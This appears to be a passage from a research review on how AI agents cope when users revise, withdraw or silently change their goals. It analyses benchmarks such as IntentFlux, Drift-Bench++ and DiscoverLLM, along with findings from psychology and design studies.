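The hard conversations are almost three times as long as the easy ones, but length seems to explain only a small part of the losses. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3.5-122B all the final requirements in the first message and then having the user confirm, turn after turn, that nothing had changed. These conversations had exactly as many turns as the ones with changes, and about as much text from the user. With partial credit included, the model averaged 0.778 from a single message, 0.734 in the long conversations without changes and 0.469 in the ones with changes.

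Length alone therefore lowers scores only slightly on most of these tasks. The exception is maths, where the model scored 0.952 from a single message and 0.667 in both long conversations, with and without changes, so the changes did not lower the score further. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in the unchanged conversation to the model committing to an answer too early.

The control does not show that revisions caused the rest of the loss, because one of the two long conversations states the whole goal at the start, while the other reveals it gradually and revises it. The gap of 0.265 between them could come from the revisions, the gradual disclosure or both. The fall from 0.778 to 0.469 is 40%, close to the average loss of 39% that Laban, Hayashi and colleagues found when they revealed fixed goals gradually. The models and tasks differ, so the near-match may be a coincidence, but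 it means that gradual disclosure alone could account for the whole loss.

Zhang and colleagues left competing values out of the control because including them would reintroduce the effect being tested. That is a good reason to omit stale requirements, but a control can omit them without stating everything in the first message. A second control could reveal the final requirements one at a time, change none of them, and run for the same number of turns.

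The difference between the easy and hard conditions gives a better idea of how much the changes lower scores, because both conditions reveal the goal gradually and end with the same requirements. Averaged over the eight models, the full-credit rate is 60% when the goal is stated directly, 36% in the easy condition, 30% in the medium one and 22% in the hard one. Of the 39 points lost between the direct and hard conditions, 24 are lost in the easy condition, which has few changes, so much of that drop could come from revealing the goal gradually. The other 15 points are lost as the user introduces and retracts more requirements, which also makes the conversation longer.

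The number of revisions helps explain why losses were larger in IntentFlux than in the earlier experiment, where the user made only two. In a separate maths test, Tack and colleagues increased the number of revisions, and accuracy declined gradually for all four models. A small loss per revision could therefore add up to a large one over a long conversation. However, we can't estimate the loss per revision by comparing IntentFlux with the earlier experiment, because IntentFlux increases replaced values, withdrawn constraints and turns all at once.

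Newer models working in a web browser do not consistently score lower when the user replaces a requirement than when the user only adds some. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 181 tasks in which the user adds or replaces requirements while the agent is browsing. On the shorter navigation tasks, all five scored lower with replacements than with additions alone. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, satisfied 70% of the requirements with replacements and 86% with additions alone. On the longer research tasks, all five scored higher with replacements. The tasks with additions and those with replacements were not matched, so differences in the tasks themselves could explain both results.

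Gradual disclosure did not consistently worsen results in the browser either. Zhang, Zhou and their co-authors took 30 tasks in which the user only adds requirements and compared them with versions that gave all the requirements at the start. Across the five models, adding requirements during the work improved 32% of the results, worsened 28% and left the rest unchanged.

### Checking for the old requirement itself

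A lower score after a change doesn't prove that the agent followed an outdated requirement. Zhang and colleagues read conversations that contained a deletion and found that agents often correctly left out the deleted requirement. In tool calls, a common mistake after a replacement was to put the new value in the wrong field, which means the agent had noticed the change but applied it incorrectly.

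Measuring stale requirements directly requires checking the agent's output for them. Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, did this with 67 short programming tasks. The user asks for several extra helper functions that do nothing, then later withdraws the request for one of them. A program checks whether the final code still contains it. Qwen3-8B, a small model, included the withdrawn function in 1% of cases when the user had asked for two helpers, 24% with five and 40% with eight. Two stronger models never included it in about 600 attempts each.

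The model wrote code only once, at the end of the conversation, so it could not have been copying its own earlier code. The rate was already 23% right after the withdrawal and did not rise measurably over later turns. Strong models seem to obey a clearly withdrawn instruction only rarely, at least when the instruction is this simple. Their large losses on IntentFlux probably have other causes too, such as misapplying the new value or losing track of requirements that still hold.

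A study of database queries gives some evidence that withdrawals are harder to handle than replacements. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on conversations in which the user changes one part of a query after the first attempt. Removing a filter was the hardest kind of change for 10 of the 12, although it leaves the simplest query. GPT-5.4 responded correctly to 42% of these removals, compared with 62% of changes to what the query should display. Liu, Lin and colleagues think the hard part is working out which earlier requirement the user is taking back.

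They also report that every model recognised at least 94.9% of the changes but wrote a correct new query only about half the time. This gap overstates how much difficulty the changes caused, for two reasons. First, the measure counts a change as recognised whenever the new query drops or alters any part of the old one, even the wrong part. Second, many of the failures began before the change. In one conversation, the user asks for coaches with disappointing seasons between 2000 and 2010, then for all years. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly removes the date filter, but the query is still wrong because the model had already used the coaches' win–loss records instead of the teams'.

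Training that helps a model meet fixed requirements can make it worse at dropping withdrawn ones. *StateWise* (2026) reports that training a Llama model to satisfy constraints in single messages made it more likely to keep obeying constraints the user had withdrawn. The paper's own training method, which uses conversations with changing constraints, reduced this error by 8 to 22 points compared with supervised training on the model's own outputs. It also lowered scores on some tests where constraints only accumulate, so developers may have to accept worse performance on accumulating constraints to get better performance on withdrawn ones.

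### Keeping a list of what still holds

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called StateForge. After each user message, a second model, the tracker, updates a list of the requirements in force. It deletes what the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it. If the agent had already worked out the teacher's class average without the lowest mark, the tracker would delete that figure too. The agent then receives the list, placed just before the user's latest message, and a final check makes sure the answer has the right format.

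On the medium conversations, StateForge raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score from 0.367 to 0.467, and the 95% interval for the gain was 0.030 to 0.171. With two existing tools that summarise or compress the conversation, the average scores were 0.354 and 0.392. A summary can easily keep both an old value and its replacement, leaving the agent to work out which one applies. These scores are comparable only within one experiment, since the same model scored 0.469 with changes in the length comparison.

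Giving the agent the true final requirements instead of the tracker's list raised the score to 0.549, so the tracker's mistakes matter. But even with a perfect list, the agent scored well below the 0.778 it reached from a single message. As in the earlier test with correct goal summaries, the agent's input still included the old conversation.

It isn't clear that tracking each edit is what makes StateForge work. In a rerun, StateForge scored 0.428, while a plain recap of the conversation, with the same number of model calls and the same amount of text, scored 0.441. With 125 tasks, that difference could easily be due to chance. Poor tracking can also lower the score sharply. StateForge scored only 0.156 with an untrained tracker of 2 billion parameters, whereas a tracker of 9 billion did about as well as the full-size one.

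Other experiments support the general approach. Zhu combined the requirements still in force into a single specification, and the small model then produced no withdrawn functions in 2,968 attempts, although 7% to 11% of its outputs were too badly formatted to check. A one-sentence note that the requirement no longer applied helped less, reducing the rate of withdrawn functions from 13.5% to 8.7%. An irrelevant sentence of similar length made no difference.

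In the browser tests, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues had the accumulated instructions rewritten as one current goal after each change. This raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score from 0.647 to 0.718 and reduced the steps it needed. When they also restarted the browser, the score fell to 0.525 because the agent lost work that was still useful. Clearing the conversation history without rewriting the goal barely changed the score, which was 0.648.

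### When the user repeats the final goal

The tests on IntentFlux's 125 tasks end with a written answer. To test whether the loss also appears when an agent acts on the user's behalf, Zhang and colleagues ran 100 further tasks in a simulated environment where Qwen3.5-122B uses tools to handle deliveries, in-store services and travel. A judge scored how many of the user's requirements the model satisfied.

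| Condition | Average score | Tasks solved completely |
|---|---|---|
| Final goal stated directly | 0.697 | 19% |
| Goal changes, no restatement at the end | 0.594 | 19% |
| Goal changes, user restates the final goal at the end | 0.720 | 19% |

Without a restatement of the final goal, the changes lowered partial credit by 0.103 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.180). When the simulated user closed by repeating the final goal, the loss disappeared. The original design included this restatement, so without the added condition that removed it, the test would have suggested that changing goals did no harm. Any benchmark in which the simulated user sums up before the agent finishes risks missing the loss in the same way, because the last message gives the agent the full final goal. The loss here is modest, since it appeared only in partial credit and the share of tasks solved completely did not change.

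### What a fixed-intent score predicts

On the 125 tasks, single-message scores were 19 to 45 points higher than scores from conversations in which the user's goal changed, across all 24 comparisons. No single correction would fix this, because the gap depends on how many changes the user makes and the type of task. The conversations also revealed the goal gradually, so a benchmark that gradually reveals a fixed goal would probably come closer than a single-message test, but Zhang and colleagues did not run that comparison.

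A single-message score may fairly predict results for users who finish by restating everything they want. In the live test it was slightly too low, at 0.697 against 0.720. But on the 125 tasks the same model scored only 0.549 when it had the exact final requirements, so a complete restatement does not reliably undo the effects of the earlier conversation.

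## Clarifying questions when the goal changes without notice

In most of the tests so far, the simulated user announced each change of goal, so the agent could learn about it by reading. In a silent change, the user does not fully announce the new goal. A shopper who no longer wants black jeans may just turn down the pair the agent has found, and the agent then has to ask or guess why. Fixed-intent benchmarks suggest that asking should help, but in *LHAW*, for example, the user's answers stayed true for the rest of the conversation. When a goal changes silently, an answer that was correct when the user gave it can be wrong two messages later.

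Liu, Lin and colleagues put ambiguous requests and a change of goal into the same conversations, but their simulated users stated the change. *Beyond Oracle Communication* introduces Drift-Bench++, a benchmark in which simulated users often change goals without saying so. One of its experiments also removes the goal changes and keeps everything else the same, which makes it the most direct test of whether skill at asking questions carries over from fixed goals to changing ones.

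### How Drift-Bench++ hides a goal and changes it

The tasks come from WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product and buys it, and from the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench. The researchers break each task into separate requirements. For instance, one shopper wants wide-leg, regular-fit jeans with tummy control, in black, size 3X-Large, for under $20. Fourteen possible purchases meet all of these requirements.

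A language model then writes an opening request with a fault in it. The eleven types of fault come from *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark with fixed goals. They include leaving out a requirement, giving a wrong value, assuming something false and using an ambiguous phrase. In one faulty version of the jeans request, the shopper asks for "options that fit my budget" without mentioning the $20 limit.

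Each request must pass three checks to enter the benchmark. Two language models must independently identify the same fault, and a program confirms that only the intended information is hidden. The program then works out the right answer to the request as worded. Without the price limit, 25 purchases qualify instead of 14, so the missing detail matters. For a fault such as off-topic rambling, the right answer must stay the same. These checks rejected 31% of the candidates on WebShop and nearly half on the other two, leaving 2,543 requests.

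The default user starts with 10 points of patience. Each question uses up 2 points and each rejected proposal uses up 4, while searching the shop or looking up an order uses none. An agent can therefore ask at most five questions. When too few points remain for another question, the agent has to submit its best answer.

For each task, the researchers also prepared a set of alternative goals, each with its own answer key. The user may add, drop or replace a requirement, or move to a different task. A change can occur when the user's patience falls to a preset level or when the agent asks about something the user might reconsider. The user does not announce the change, but later replies and the final verdict are based on the new goal.

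Each user has a fixed number of opportunities to change the goal (one for the default user, two for some others), and this limit is the same for every agent. A change caused by a question uses up one of these opportunities, so asking can make a change happen earlier but cannot raise the maximum. If every question could add another change, an agent that asked a lot would face more changes than one that never asked, and the agent that never asked would look more reliable than it is.

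The pool doesn't make the average number of changes exactly equal. The default user has one opportunity to change goals, at the first contact with the agent, and does so 60% of the time. If the agent opens with a question on a topic the user might reconsider, the question has a 20% chance of causing a change, and the usual 60% applies to the remaining cases, for a total of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. The comparison is therefore a little harsh on agents that open with relevant questions.

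These rules also mean that the main results cover a single early change. If an agent opens with a question, the answer fits the original goal, which may change immediately afterwards.

### One purchase and seven measures

In one WebShop conversation, a shopper wants natural hair extensions, 22 inches long in a pack of eight, for under $120. She specifies the length and type of hair in her request but says only that her budget "has a good upper limit". The agent finds a suitable product, then asks whether she wants uncoloured hair and what her maximum budget is. She answers that she wants natural black and can spend up to $120. The question also makes her want quality materials, but she doesn't tell the agent this.

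The agent then tries to buy the product from a page where nothing is selected, and the shopper rejects the attempt. Before the agent tries again, a second silent change drops two requirements, quality materials and natural hair. The agent goes back to the right page and buys the product, and the checker accepts the purchase.

Applying the benchmark's definitions to this purchase gives the following results.

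| Measure | What it counts | This purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The final answer's score against the goal at that moment | Full score |
| Aim | The share of questions that concern a requirement still hidden from the agent | 100% (one question, which covers the hidden budget) |
| Recovery | Whether the agent learned every hidden requirement of the final goal | Yes |
| Earned | Success achieved with full recovery | Full score |
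| Inferred | Success achieved without full recovery | None |
| Staleness | Among failures after a change in the right answer, the share that would have met the previous goal | Does not apply |
| PostShift | Success in conversations where a change altered the right answer | Full score, if either change did so |

Recovery includes what the agent learns from answers to questions, from rejections, and from the shop's pages. Earned and Inferred add up to the average Success in conversations where something was hidden.

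The agent did well on these measures but showed no sign of noticing either change. The second change happened to cancel the first, so the agent never needed to know about the requirement for quality materials. If that requirement had stood and the product had not met it, the same purchase could have counted towards Staleness, because it matched what the shopper had wanted before.

A user who changes goals without notice may still reveal the change when asked. In a retail example, a customer starts by exchanging a desk lamp. When the agent asks for confirmation, the customer replies, "Oh, wait, that's not the exchange I need actually!" and asks to exchange two items from another order, an espresso machine and a laptop. When the agent asks for confirmation again, the customer returns to the lamp but wants a different replacement. An agent that had not asked would not have learned of either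 change, so the benefit of asking depends partly on how readily the simulated user answers.

### Where asking helps

In the main test, all eleven agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each request had one fault, and the goal could change. On the retail tasks, an agent that asked free-form questions whenever it was unsure had a Success of 67.57%, compared with 49.85% for one that could not ask. On the airline tasks, the figures were 55.30% and 46.64%. Asking barely helped on WebShop, where it raised Success from 52.54% to 54.80%.

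The researchers attribute the difference to the consequences of a mistake, since the retail and airline agents change orders and bookings. The scoring probably contributes too. WebShop gives partial credit for a purchase that meets some of the requirements, while the other tasks are pass or fail, so a missed detail usually lowers the score less on WebShop.

The small gain on WebShop also depends on the model and the request. DeepSeek benefited least of the five models tested, while the other four gained between 4.8 and 7.5 points from plain questions. When the researchers put four faults into each request, DeepSeek's gain rose to 13.7 points. On the airline tasks with four faults, the agent that could not ask questions solved 6.83%, and the one that could ask plain questions solved 46.50%.

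The paper states that asking consistently improves performance, but Belief Graph, one of its seven published questioning methods, is an exception on WebShop. Belief Graph keeps a map of the uncertain parts of the user's goal and asks about the part that matters most for the decision. It scored 45.60% on WebShop, about 7 points below the agent that asked nothing, and learned all the hidden requirements in only 14% of conversations, compared with 34% for plain questions. On the retail tasks, it scored 62.28%, well above the result without questions.

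Belief Graph also had the lowest Staleness on WebShop, at 4.4%. This isn't necessarily a strength, because Staleness is measured only on failures, and most of this agent's failed purchases would not have met the previous goal either.

### The same tasks with and without changes

To measure how much the goal changes hurt the agents' results, the researchers reran three agents with the changes switched off and kept the requests, tools, patience rules and answer checks the same. They reran the agent that asks no questions, the agent that asks plain questions, and the most elaborate agent, Self-Evolving. Self-Evolving keeps a list of the user's current requirements, checks each proposal against it, and uses its finished conversations to write lessons about which questions are worth asking.

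The table gives Success in percent. The last column covers only conversations in which a change altered the right answer.

| Tasks | Agent | Fixed goal | Goal may change | Loss in points | Right answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | No questions | 61.6 | 52.5 | 9.1 | 45.9 |
| WebShop | Plain questions | 62.5 | 54.8 | 7.7 | 48.8 |
| WebShop | Self-Evolving | 62.7 | 58.0 | 4.7 | 53.3 |
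| Retail | No questions | 73.4 | 49.9 | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Retail | Plain questions | 86.9 | 67.6 | 19.3 | 56.1 |
| Retail | Self-Evolving | 86.4 | 71.4 | 15.0 | 60.5 |
| Airline | No questions | 56.9 | 46.6 | 10.3 | 28.7 |
| Airline | Plain questions | 62.5 | 55.3 | 7.2 | 40.8 |
| Airline | Self-Evolving | 63.1 | 59.5 | 3.6 | 36.8 |

Scores from tests with fixed goals clearly do not carry over, since every agent did worse on every set of tasks when goals could change. These losses understate the effect of a change, because the goal stayed the same in about a third or more of the conversations. With plain questions, an agent that solved 87% of the retail tasks with fixed goals solved 56% of those in which the right answer changed.

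The conclusion that asking helps still holds when goals can change, and the gain in points is at least as large. Plain questions added 13.5 points on the retail tasks when goals were fixed and 17.7 when they could change. The gain rose from 5.6 to 8.7 points on the airline tasks and from 0.9 to 2.3 on WebShop. However, asking prevented about a third of the retail failures when goals could change, compared with about half when they were fixed, because there were many more failures to prevent.

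The experiment can't show how much of the loss comes from leaving the changes unannounced, because switching off the changes removes both the new goal and the lack of an announcement. In the earlier test by Tack and colleagues, two announced revisions lowered GPT-5.5's score by at most four points. This suggests that the lack of an announcement matters, but the tasks and models were different. A third run with the same changes, this time announced, would separate the two effects.

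Timing may also account for some of the retail losses. An agent that asks no questions first contacts the user when it submits its finished work. The default user can change the goal at that point, after the agent has already exchanged the item. In τ-bench, the shop allowed only one exchange per order, which is why the agent serving Yusuf Rossi failed. If the same rule applies here, some of the new goals were already impossible when the user changed to them. An agent that asks a question first triggers the change before it modifies the order, and can still find out about the change by asking again.

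The final check is more lenient than τ-bench's in another way. After a change, the agent must complete the actions the current goal requires, but the rest of the database doesn't have to match exactly. The agent can therefore pass after carrying out both the old request and the new one, even if a real customer would have to deal with the unwanted exchange.

### Whether better questioners lose less

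The researchers conclude that stronger clarification methods "degrade less when shifts are introduced". The average losses fit this on all three sets of tasks, where the agent that asked nothing lost the most and Self-Evolving lost the least. But the claim about stronger and weaker methods depends on comparing Self-Evolving with plain questions, because an agent that cannot ask has no clarification method.

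In that comparison, Self-Evolving lost 3.0 points less on WebShop, 4.3 less on the retail tasks and 3.6 less on the airline tasks. Each score is an average of three runs, and the standard deviation between runs was as high as 4.5 points. Any one of these differences could be noise, but all three favor Self-Evolving, which is some evidence of a real advantage.

On the airline tasks, the last column of the table shows that Self-Evolving succeeded 36.8% of the time when the right answer changed, compared with 40.8% for the agent with plain questions. Both figures are imprecise, but they don't suggest that Self-Evolving coped better with these changes. Its smaller average loss on the airline tasks must come from the other conversations.

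Recovery and Earned do not follow the order of the Success losses either.

| Tasks | Agent | Recovery, fixed → may change | Earned, fixed → may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Plain questions | 61.3 → 33.9 | 37.4 → 19.2 |
| WebShop | Self-Evolving | 76.6 → 47.9 | 45.6 → 28.9 |
| Retail | No questions | 73.8 → 36.9 | 55.9 → 27.6 |
| Retail | Plain questions | 81.9 → 42.2 | 69.9 → 31.3 |
| Retail | Self-Evolving | 83.3 → 49.7 | 69.3 → 36.5 |
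| Airline | No questions | 28.7 → 24.0 | 11.8 → 9.6 |
| Airline | Plain questions | 47.7 → 37.3 | 23.7 → 18.7 |
| Airline | Self-Evolving | 53.3 → 40.7 | 27.4 → 20.8 |

WebShop has no such figures for the agent without questions. On the airline tasks the order is reversed. Self-Evolving lost the most on both measures, and the agent without questions lost the least, partly because it had learned little to begin with. Self-Evolving still had the highest Recovery on all three sets of tasks, meaning that it recovered the whole goal most often.

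A smaller loss could also have causes other than better questions. Unlike the plain agent, Self-Evolving keeps a list of requirements, runs checks before submitting, learns lessons from earlier conversations in the same run, and can see the remaining patience score. When goals could change, those lessons came from conversations with changing goals, which gave Self-Evolving practice that the plain agent didn't have.

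A simpler agent that kept the list but did not check proposals or write lessons scored 56.3% on WebShop, 69.2% on the retail tasks and 57.7% on the airline tasks when goals could change. Each score is roughly halfway between those of plain questions and Self-Evolving. Keeping track of the current requirements may therefore explain a good part of Self-Evolving's advantage over plain questions, which fits the gains Zhang and colleagues found from such a list when the user announced the changes. Running the simpler agent with fixed goals would show whether the list specifically reduces the loss from changing goals.

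Asking questions reduced the number of outdated results on the retail tasks, which fits the idea that better questioners handle changes better. Staleness, the share of an agent's failures that were outdated results, still rose from 66% for the agent without questions to 72% with plain questions and 74% for Self-Evolving, but the better agents failed less often. Multiplying each share by the agent's failure rate after a change gives outdated results in about 44%, 32% and 29% of all conversations in which the right answer changed, assuming that the checker could test every failure against the old goal.

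### One ability or two

The researchers also conclude that clarifying a fixed goal and keeping up with a changing one are "empirically separable capabilities". The retail results provide the best evidence. With fixed goals, plain questions and Self-Evolving scored nearly the same on both Success and Recovery. When goals could change, Self-Evolving scored 3.8 points higher on Success and 7.5 points higher on Recovery. If both kinds of task relied on a single ability, two agents that scored the same on one should also score the same on the other.

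The size of the lead is uncertain because Success varied by 2 to 3 points between runs for these agents, and Self-Evolving's Recovery varied by almost 5. WebShop gives weaker support because Self-Evolving was already better at asking questions there when goals were fixed. The two agents again had nearly the same Success with fixed goals, but Self-Evolving recovered the whole goal in 77% of conversations, compared with 61% for the plain agent.

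The two conclusions are also in tension. If better questioners generally lose less when goals change, then skill at clarifying fixed goals predicts skill at following changes, and a fixed-intent benchmark would be a useful guide to both. Clear evidence that the abilities are separate would be one agent that is excellent at clarifying fixed goals but poor at following changes, and another with the opposite pattern. None of the three agents fits either pattern. The study ran its eight other agents only with changing goals, so rerunning them with fixed goals would be a much better test.

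Tests with fixed goals correctly showed that someone choosing an agent should pick one that can ask clarifying questions. They could not have shown which of the two questioning agents would do better once goals changed, because the two agents' Success scores were within one point of each other on every set of tasks.

### Good questions that leave the goal incomplete

Benchmarks often assess questions for relevance, which is roughly what Aim measures. An agent can score high on Aim and still understand the goal poorly. With GPT-5.5 on WebShop, moving from plain questions to Self-Evolving raised Aim from 68.8% to 76.0%, but Recovery fell from 19.5% to 13.2% and Success from 50.8% to 48.0%. This was the only one of 15 combinations of model and task set in which Self-Evolving did not come first among the three agents.

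The definitions make such a result possible. Suppose a user has three hidden requirements and the agent asks one question, about the price. The agent's Aim is 100% because the price was hidden, but it learned only one of the three requirements, so its Recovery is zero. GPT-5.5 also finished with slightly more patience left under Self-Evolving, which could mean it asked fewer questions, although fewer rejected proposals would have the same effect.

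Aim also rises when there is more to find out. With plain questions on the retail tasks, it rose from 29.6% with fixed goals to 58.6% when goals could change, while Recovery fell from 81.9% to 42.2%. The researchers say that changing goals make relevant uncertainty more visible. A simpler explanation is that a change gives the user new hidden requirements, so the same question is more likely to be about one of them. Aim scores from fixed and changing goals are therefore hard to compare, because a higher score need not mean that the agent chooses better questions.

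An agent can get a good result without learning the complete goal. On the retail tasks, GPT-5.5 with Self-Evolving had the highest Success of the five models, 79.6%, although it recovered the whole goal in only 40% of conversations. Doubao-2.0-pro recovered it in 54% but succeeded in 69.6%. GPT-5.5 apparently guessed well or carried out the tasks more reliably. *UserBench* showed the same gap between results and understanding with fixed goals, so this is one conclusion that carries over to changing goals.

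In Drift-Bench++, the user could state the value of every hidden requirement if asked. *AcCoRD* (2026), another benchmark for changing preferences, also includes hidden requirements that direct questions cannot reveal, because the user recognises them only when the agent presents relevant information.

### What real conversations add

The researchers analysed 16,596 sessions, collected over ten weeks from a company's agent platform, to check whether such problems occur outside the simulation. Each session had at least two user messages, since a correction or change requires an earlier message. The researchers used two language models from different families to judge whether later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request.

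Among the sessions on which the two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed a mismatch between what the user asked for and wanted. The judges found examples of all four families of communication fault and all four kinds of goal change. Sessions with a mismatch needed more tool calls and received lower quality scores than matched sessions without one.

This is useful evidence that the problems also occur outside the benchmark. But the 23.7% figure includes requests that were unclear from the start, so it doesn't measure how often users changed their goals. Difficult tasks could also explain both the extra work and the lower scores, so the mismatches may not have caused them. Because the sessions don't include a comparison between agents that asked questions and agents that didn't, they can't confirm the benefits of asking found in the simulation.

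Outside researchers can't check the labels because the company does not allow the release of the conversations. *Beyond Oracle Communication* also does not disclose the platform's name or how the records of users' goals and the quality scores were produced. Counting only the cases where both judges agreed removes some errors, but two language models can make the same mistake, and the cases they agree on may be the more obvious ones.

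Silent changes are especially hard to count this way because the judges could detect a change only if the user's later messages contained some sign of it. A customer who changed their mind, accepted the outdated result and left without comment would look the same in the records as one who got exactly what they wanted.

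## Users who do not yet know what they want

In nearly all the tests so far, the simulated user could answer a question about the goal, but that isn't possible for a person whose goal is still forming, like the man who wanted tarts only after he saw the photographs.

Psychologists and design researchers studied people who do not yet know what they want long before language models existed, and their work suggests that some clarifying questions will fail.

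### Preferences that depend on the question

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that when a choice is important, complex or unfamiliar, people often form their preference while they are answering. He reviews experiments that contradict the assumption in traditional economic theory that people can rank their options and that any fair way of asking produces the same ranking.

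In one of these experiments, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered bets to people on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. About half the players chose each bet, but when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each one, 88% put a higher price on the second. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% did so.

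The players' choices give a different ranking from their prices, and the data don't show which is the true one. Slovic's explanation is that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards too little, while people who choose pay more attention to the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the experiment with controls meant to remove the effect, but it persisted. Later experimenters eliminated it only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which are present when an agent asks a single question in a conversation. An agent that asks for a maximum budget could therefore reach a different conclusion about what a customer wants than one that shows the same customer two products.

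### Understanding a problem by trying solutions

Designers often find out what they are trying to achieve by drawing something and looking at it. *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation* (Schön, 1983) describes a twenty-minute meeting between Petra, an architecture student designing a school on a slope, and her teacher, Quist. Petra can see that the shape of her building is wrong but finds it hard to say why. Quist draws over her sketch, setting L-shaped classrooms into the slope at three levels. He sees from the drawing that the drops between levels, of up to five feet, could become nooks for children. A gallery that Petra had treated as a passageway becomes the main idea of the design. Asking her at the start what she wanted from the gallery would not have produced this idea.

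In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) recorded nine experienced industrial designers as each spent two and a half hours designing a litter system for Dutch trains. The designers developed the problem and the solution at the same time. One of them thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor, then learned that the train's toilets already emptied onto the rails. He was shocked and made changing that a goal too.

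All nine designers also thought of collecting newspapers separately, and all of them reported the idea as original. So did all 21 students in an earlier study with the same assignment. A goal can thus form during the work and still be predictable from the material, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to build such goals into a benchmark. However, the designs based on the shared idea differed a good deal.

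This evidence does not show that starting with a draft is always best. Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, grouped the same nine designers by how they had worked. On the judges' ten-point scales, the three who concentrated on generating solutions averaged 5.9 for creativity and 4.6 for overall quality, while the three who concentrated on defining the problem averaged 5.1 and 5.2. Groups of three are far too small to establish which approach is better, but these results do not support a general rule that drafts work better than careful questions.

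If an agent asks "What tone do you want?", a user who has no tone in mind may say "not sure", which uses up a turn, or may make up an answer, which the agent then treats as a requirement. *DimSteer* (2026), which describes a system that gives writers adjustable style controls, argues that a writer may not know in advance that a message should be less deferential, but may recognise this once the option is visible.

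### How DiscoverLLM simulates an unformed goal

*DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a simulated user and a method for training models. In the opening example, a person wants an essay about a hard lesson, in "a unique tone". They find one draft too emotional and the next too distant, and only then realise that the essay should be personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

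The simulated user's goal is a set of trees, each with a general requirement at the top and more specific ones below. Claude Sonnet 4.5 builds the trees from a finished work, such as a short story. It lists the requirements the work meets, makes them vaguer in several steps, and arranges the results by how specific they are. The average goal has about 27 requirements in five or six trees.

Let *I*ₜ be the set of requirements that the user has discovered by turn *t*. The user can discover a further requirement only if its parent in the tree is already in *I*ₜ. These candidates form the set

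*R*(*I*ₜ) = {*v* : parent(*v*) ∈ *I*ₜ, *v* ∉ *I*ₜ}.

After the agent's response *r*ₜ, the simulator adds every candidate that the response has engaged:

*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ ∪ {*v* ∈ *R*(*I*ₜ) : φ(*r*ₜ, *v*) = 1}.

Here φ equals 1 if the response asks about that specific requirement or contains a draft or option that satisfies it. The user can state only what is in *I*ₜ. Kim and colleagues call this rule the expressiveness constraint.

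Their poem example shows how the rule works. At first, the user knows only that the poem should include an animal. In the tree, "a pet" is below "an animal", and "a cat" is below "a pet". In the first turn, the agent writes a poem about a dog. A dog is a pet, so the user discovers that the animal should be a pet, but can say no more than "maybe another type of pet?" In the second turn, the agent asks what type of pet the user would like, but the user cannot answer, and nothing changes. Suppose the agent offers opening lines about a cat, a rabbit and a goldfish in the third turn. The cat matches the tree, so the user can now ask for a cat.

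Asking "Would you like a cat?" would have worked as well as showing one. A lucky guess can also save time, because the simulator keeps checking further down a tree as long as the response matches. A first poem about a cat would therefore have unlocked "a pet" and "a cat" together.

Options that are only related to what the user would want, such as a dog instead of a cat, also count. Each adds 0.25 towards a threshold that the simulator draws at random between 0 and 1. Passing the threshold moves the requirement from undiscovered to "emerging", at which point the user can hint at it. Passing it again makes the requirement discovered. This imitates how people narrow down what they want by seeing what they don't want.

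The reward for a response is the number of requirements it newly unlocks, minus a penalty for length:

reward = |*I*ₜ₊₁| − |*I*ₜ| − min(λ · max(0, *n* − τ), 1),

where *n* is the length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In most of the training, λ was 0.001 and τ was 250. A response of 750 tokens therefore loses half a point, and no response loses more than one. In the three turns with the poem, the agent earns 1, 0 and 1 if it stays brief.

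### Results with the simulated user

Kim and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. At each turn of the training conversations, two other models each wrote a response, and the response with the higher reward counted as better. Training had up to three stages: imitating the better responses (SFT), learning to prefer the better response of each pair (DPO) and, for Qwen only, training with live rewards (GRPO).

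The baselines were the untrained models, the same models prompted to help users discover what they want, and CollabLLM. Other researchers had trained CollabLLM, a version of the same Llama model, to collaborate through follow-ups and clarifying questions, on the assumption that the user has a definite goal but has not yet stated it.

The tests covered stories, news articles and drawings written as SVG code, with 100 goals of each kind and five turns per conversation. The first figure in each table cell is the percentage of requirements discovered. The second is the percentage of the most specific requirements that a final draft satisfied, as judged by GPT-5.1.

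| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | SVG drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 / 30.0 | 49.1 / 36.0 | 45.6 / 32.5 |
| Llama, prompted | 37.7 / 26.4 | 43.6 / 33.5 | 40.0 / 30.9 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 / 28.0 | 45.8 / 33.7 | 43.0 / 29.9 |
| Llama, SFT | 40.7 / 33.4 | 47.1 / 35.2 | 45.4 / 34.9 |
| Llama, DPO | 40.5 / 29.2 | 47.2 / 34.2 | 45.3 / 32.5 |
| Llama, SFT and DPO | 42.4 / 28.4 | 49.0 / 35.9 | 51.6 / 37.0 |
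| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 / 30.4 | 40.7 / 33.7 | 47.0 / 32.0 |
| Qwen, prompted | 39.0 / 30.8 | 41.3 / 33.8 | 47.0 / 35.6 |
| Qwen, SFT | 34.9 / 31.0 | 41.6 / 33.7 | 48.9 / 38.8 |
| Qwen, DPO | 42.6 / 33.5 | 42.2 / 33.3 | 46.9 / 35.1 |
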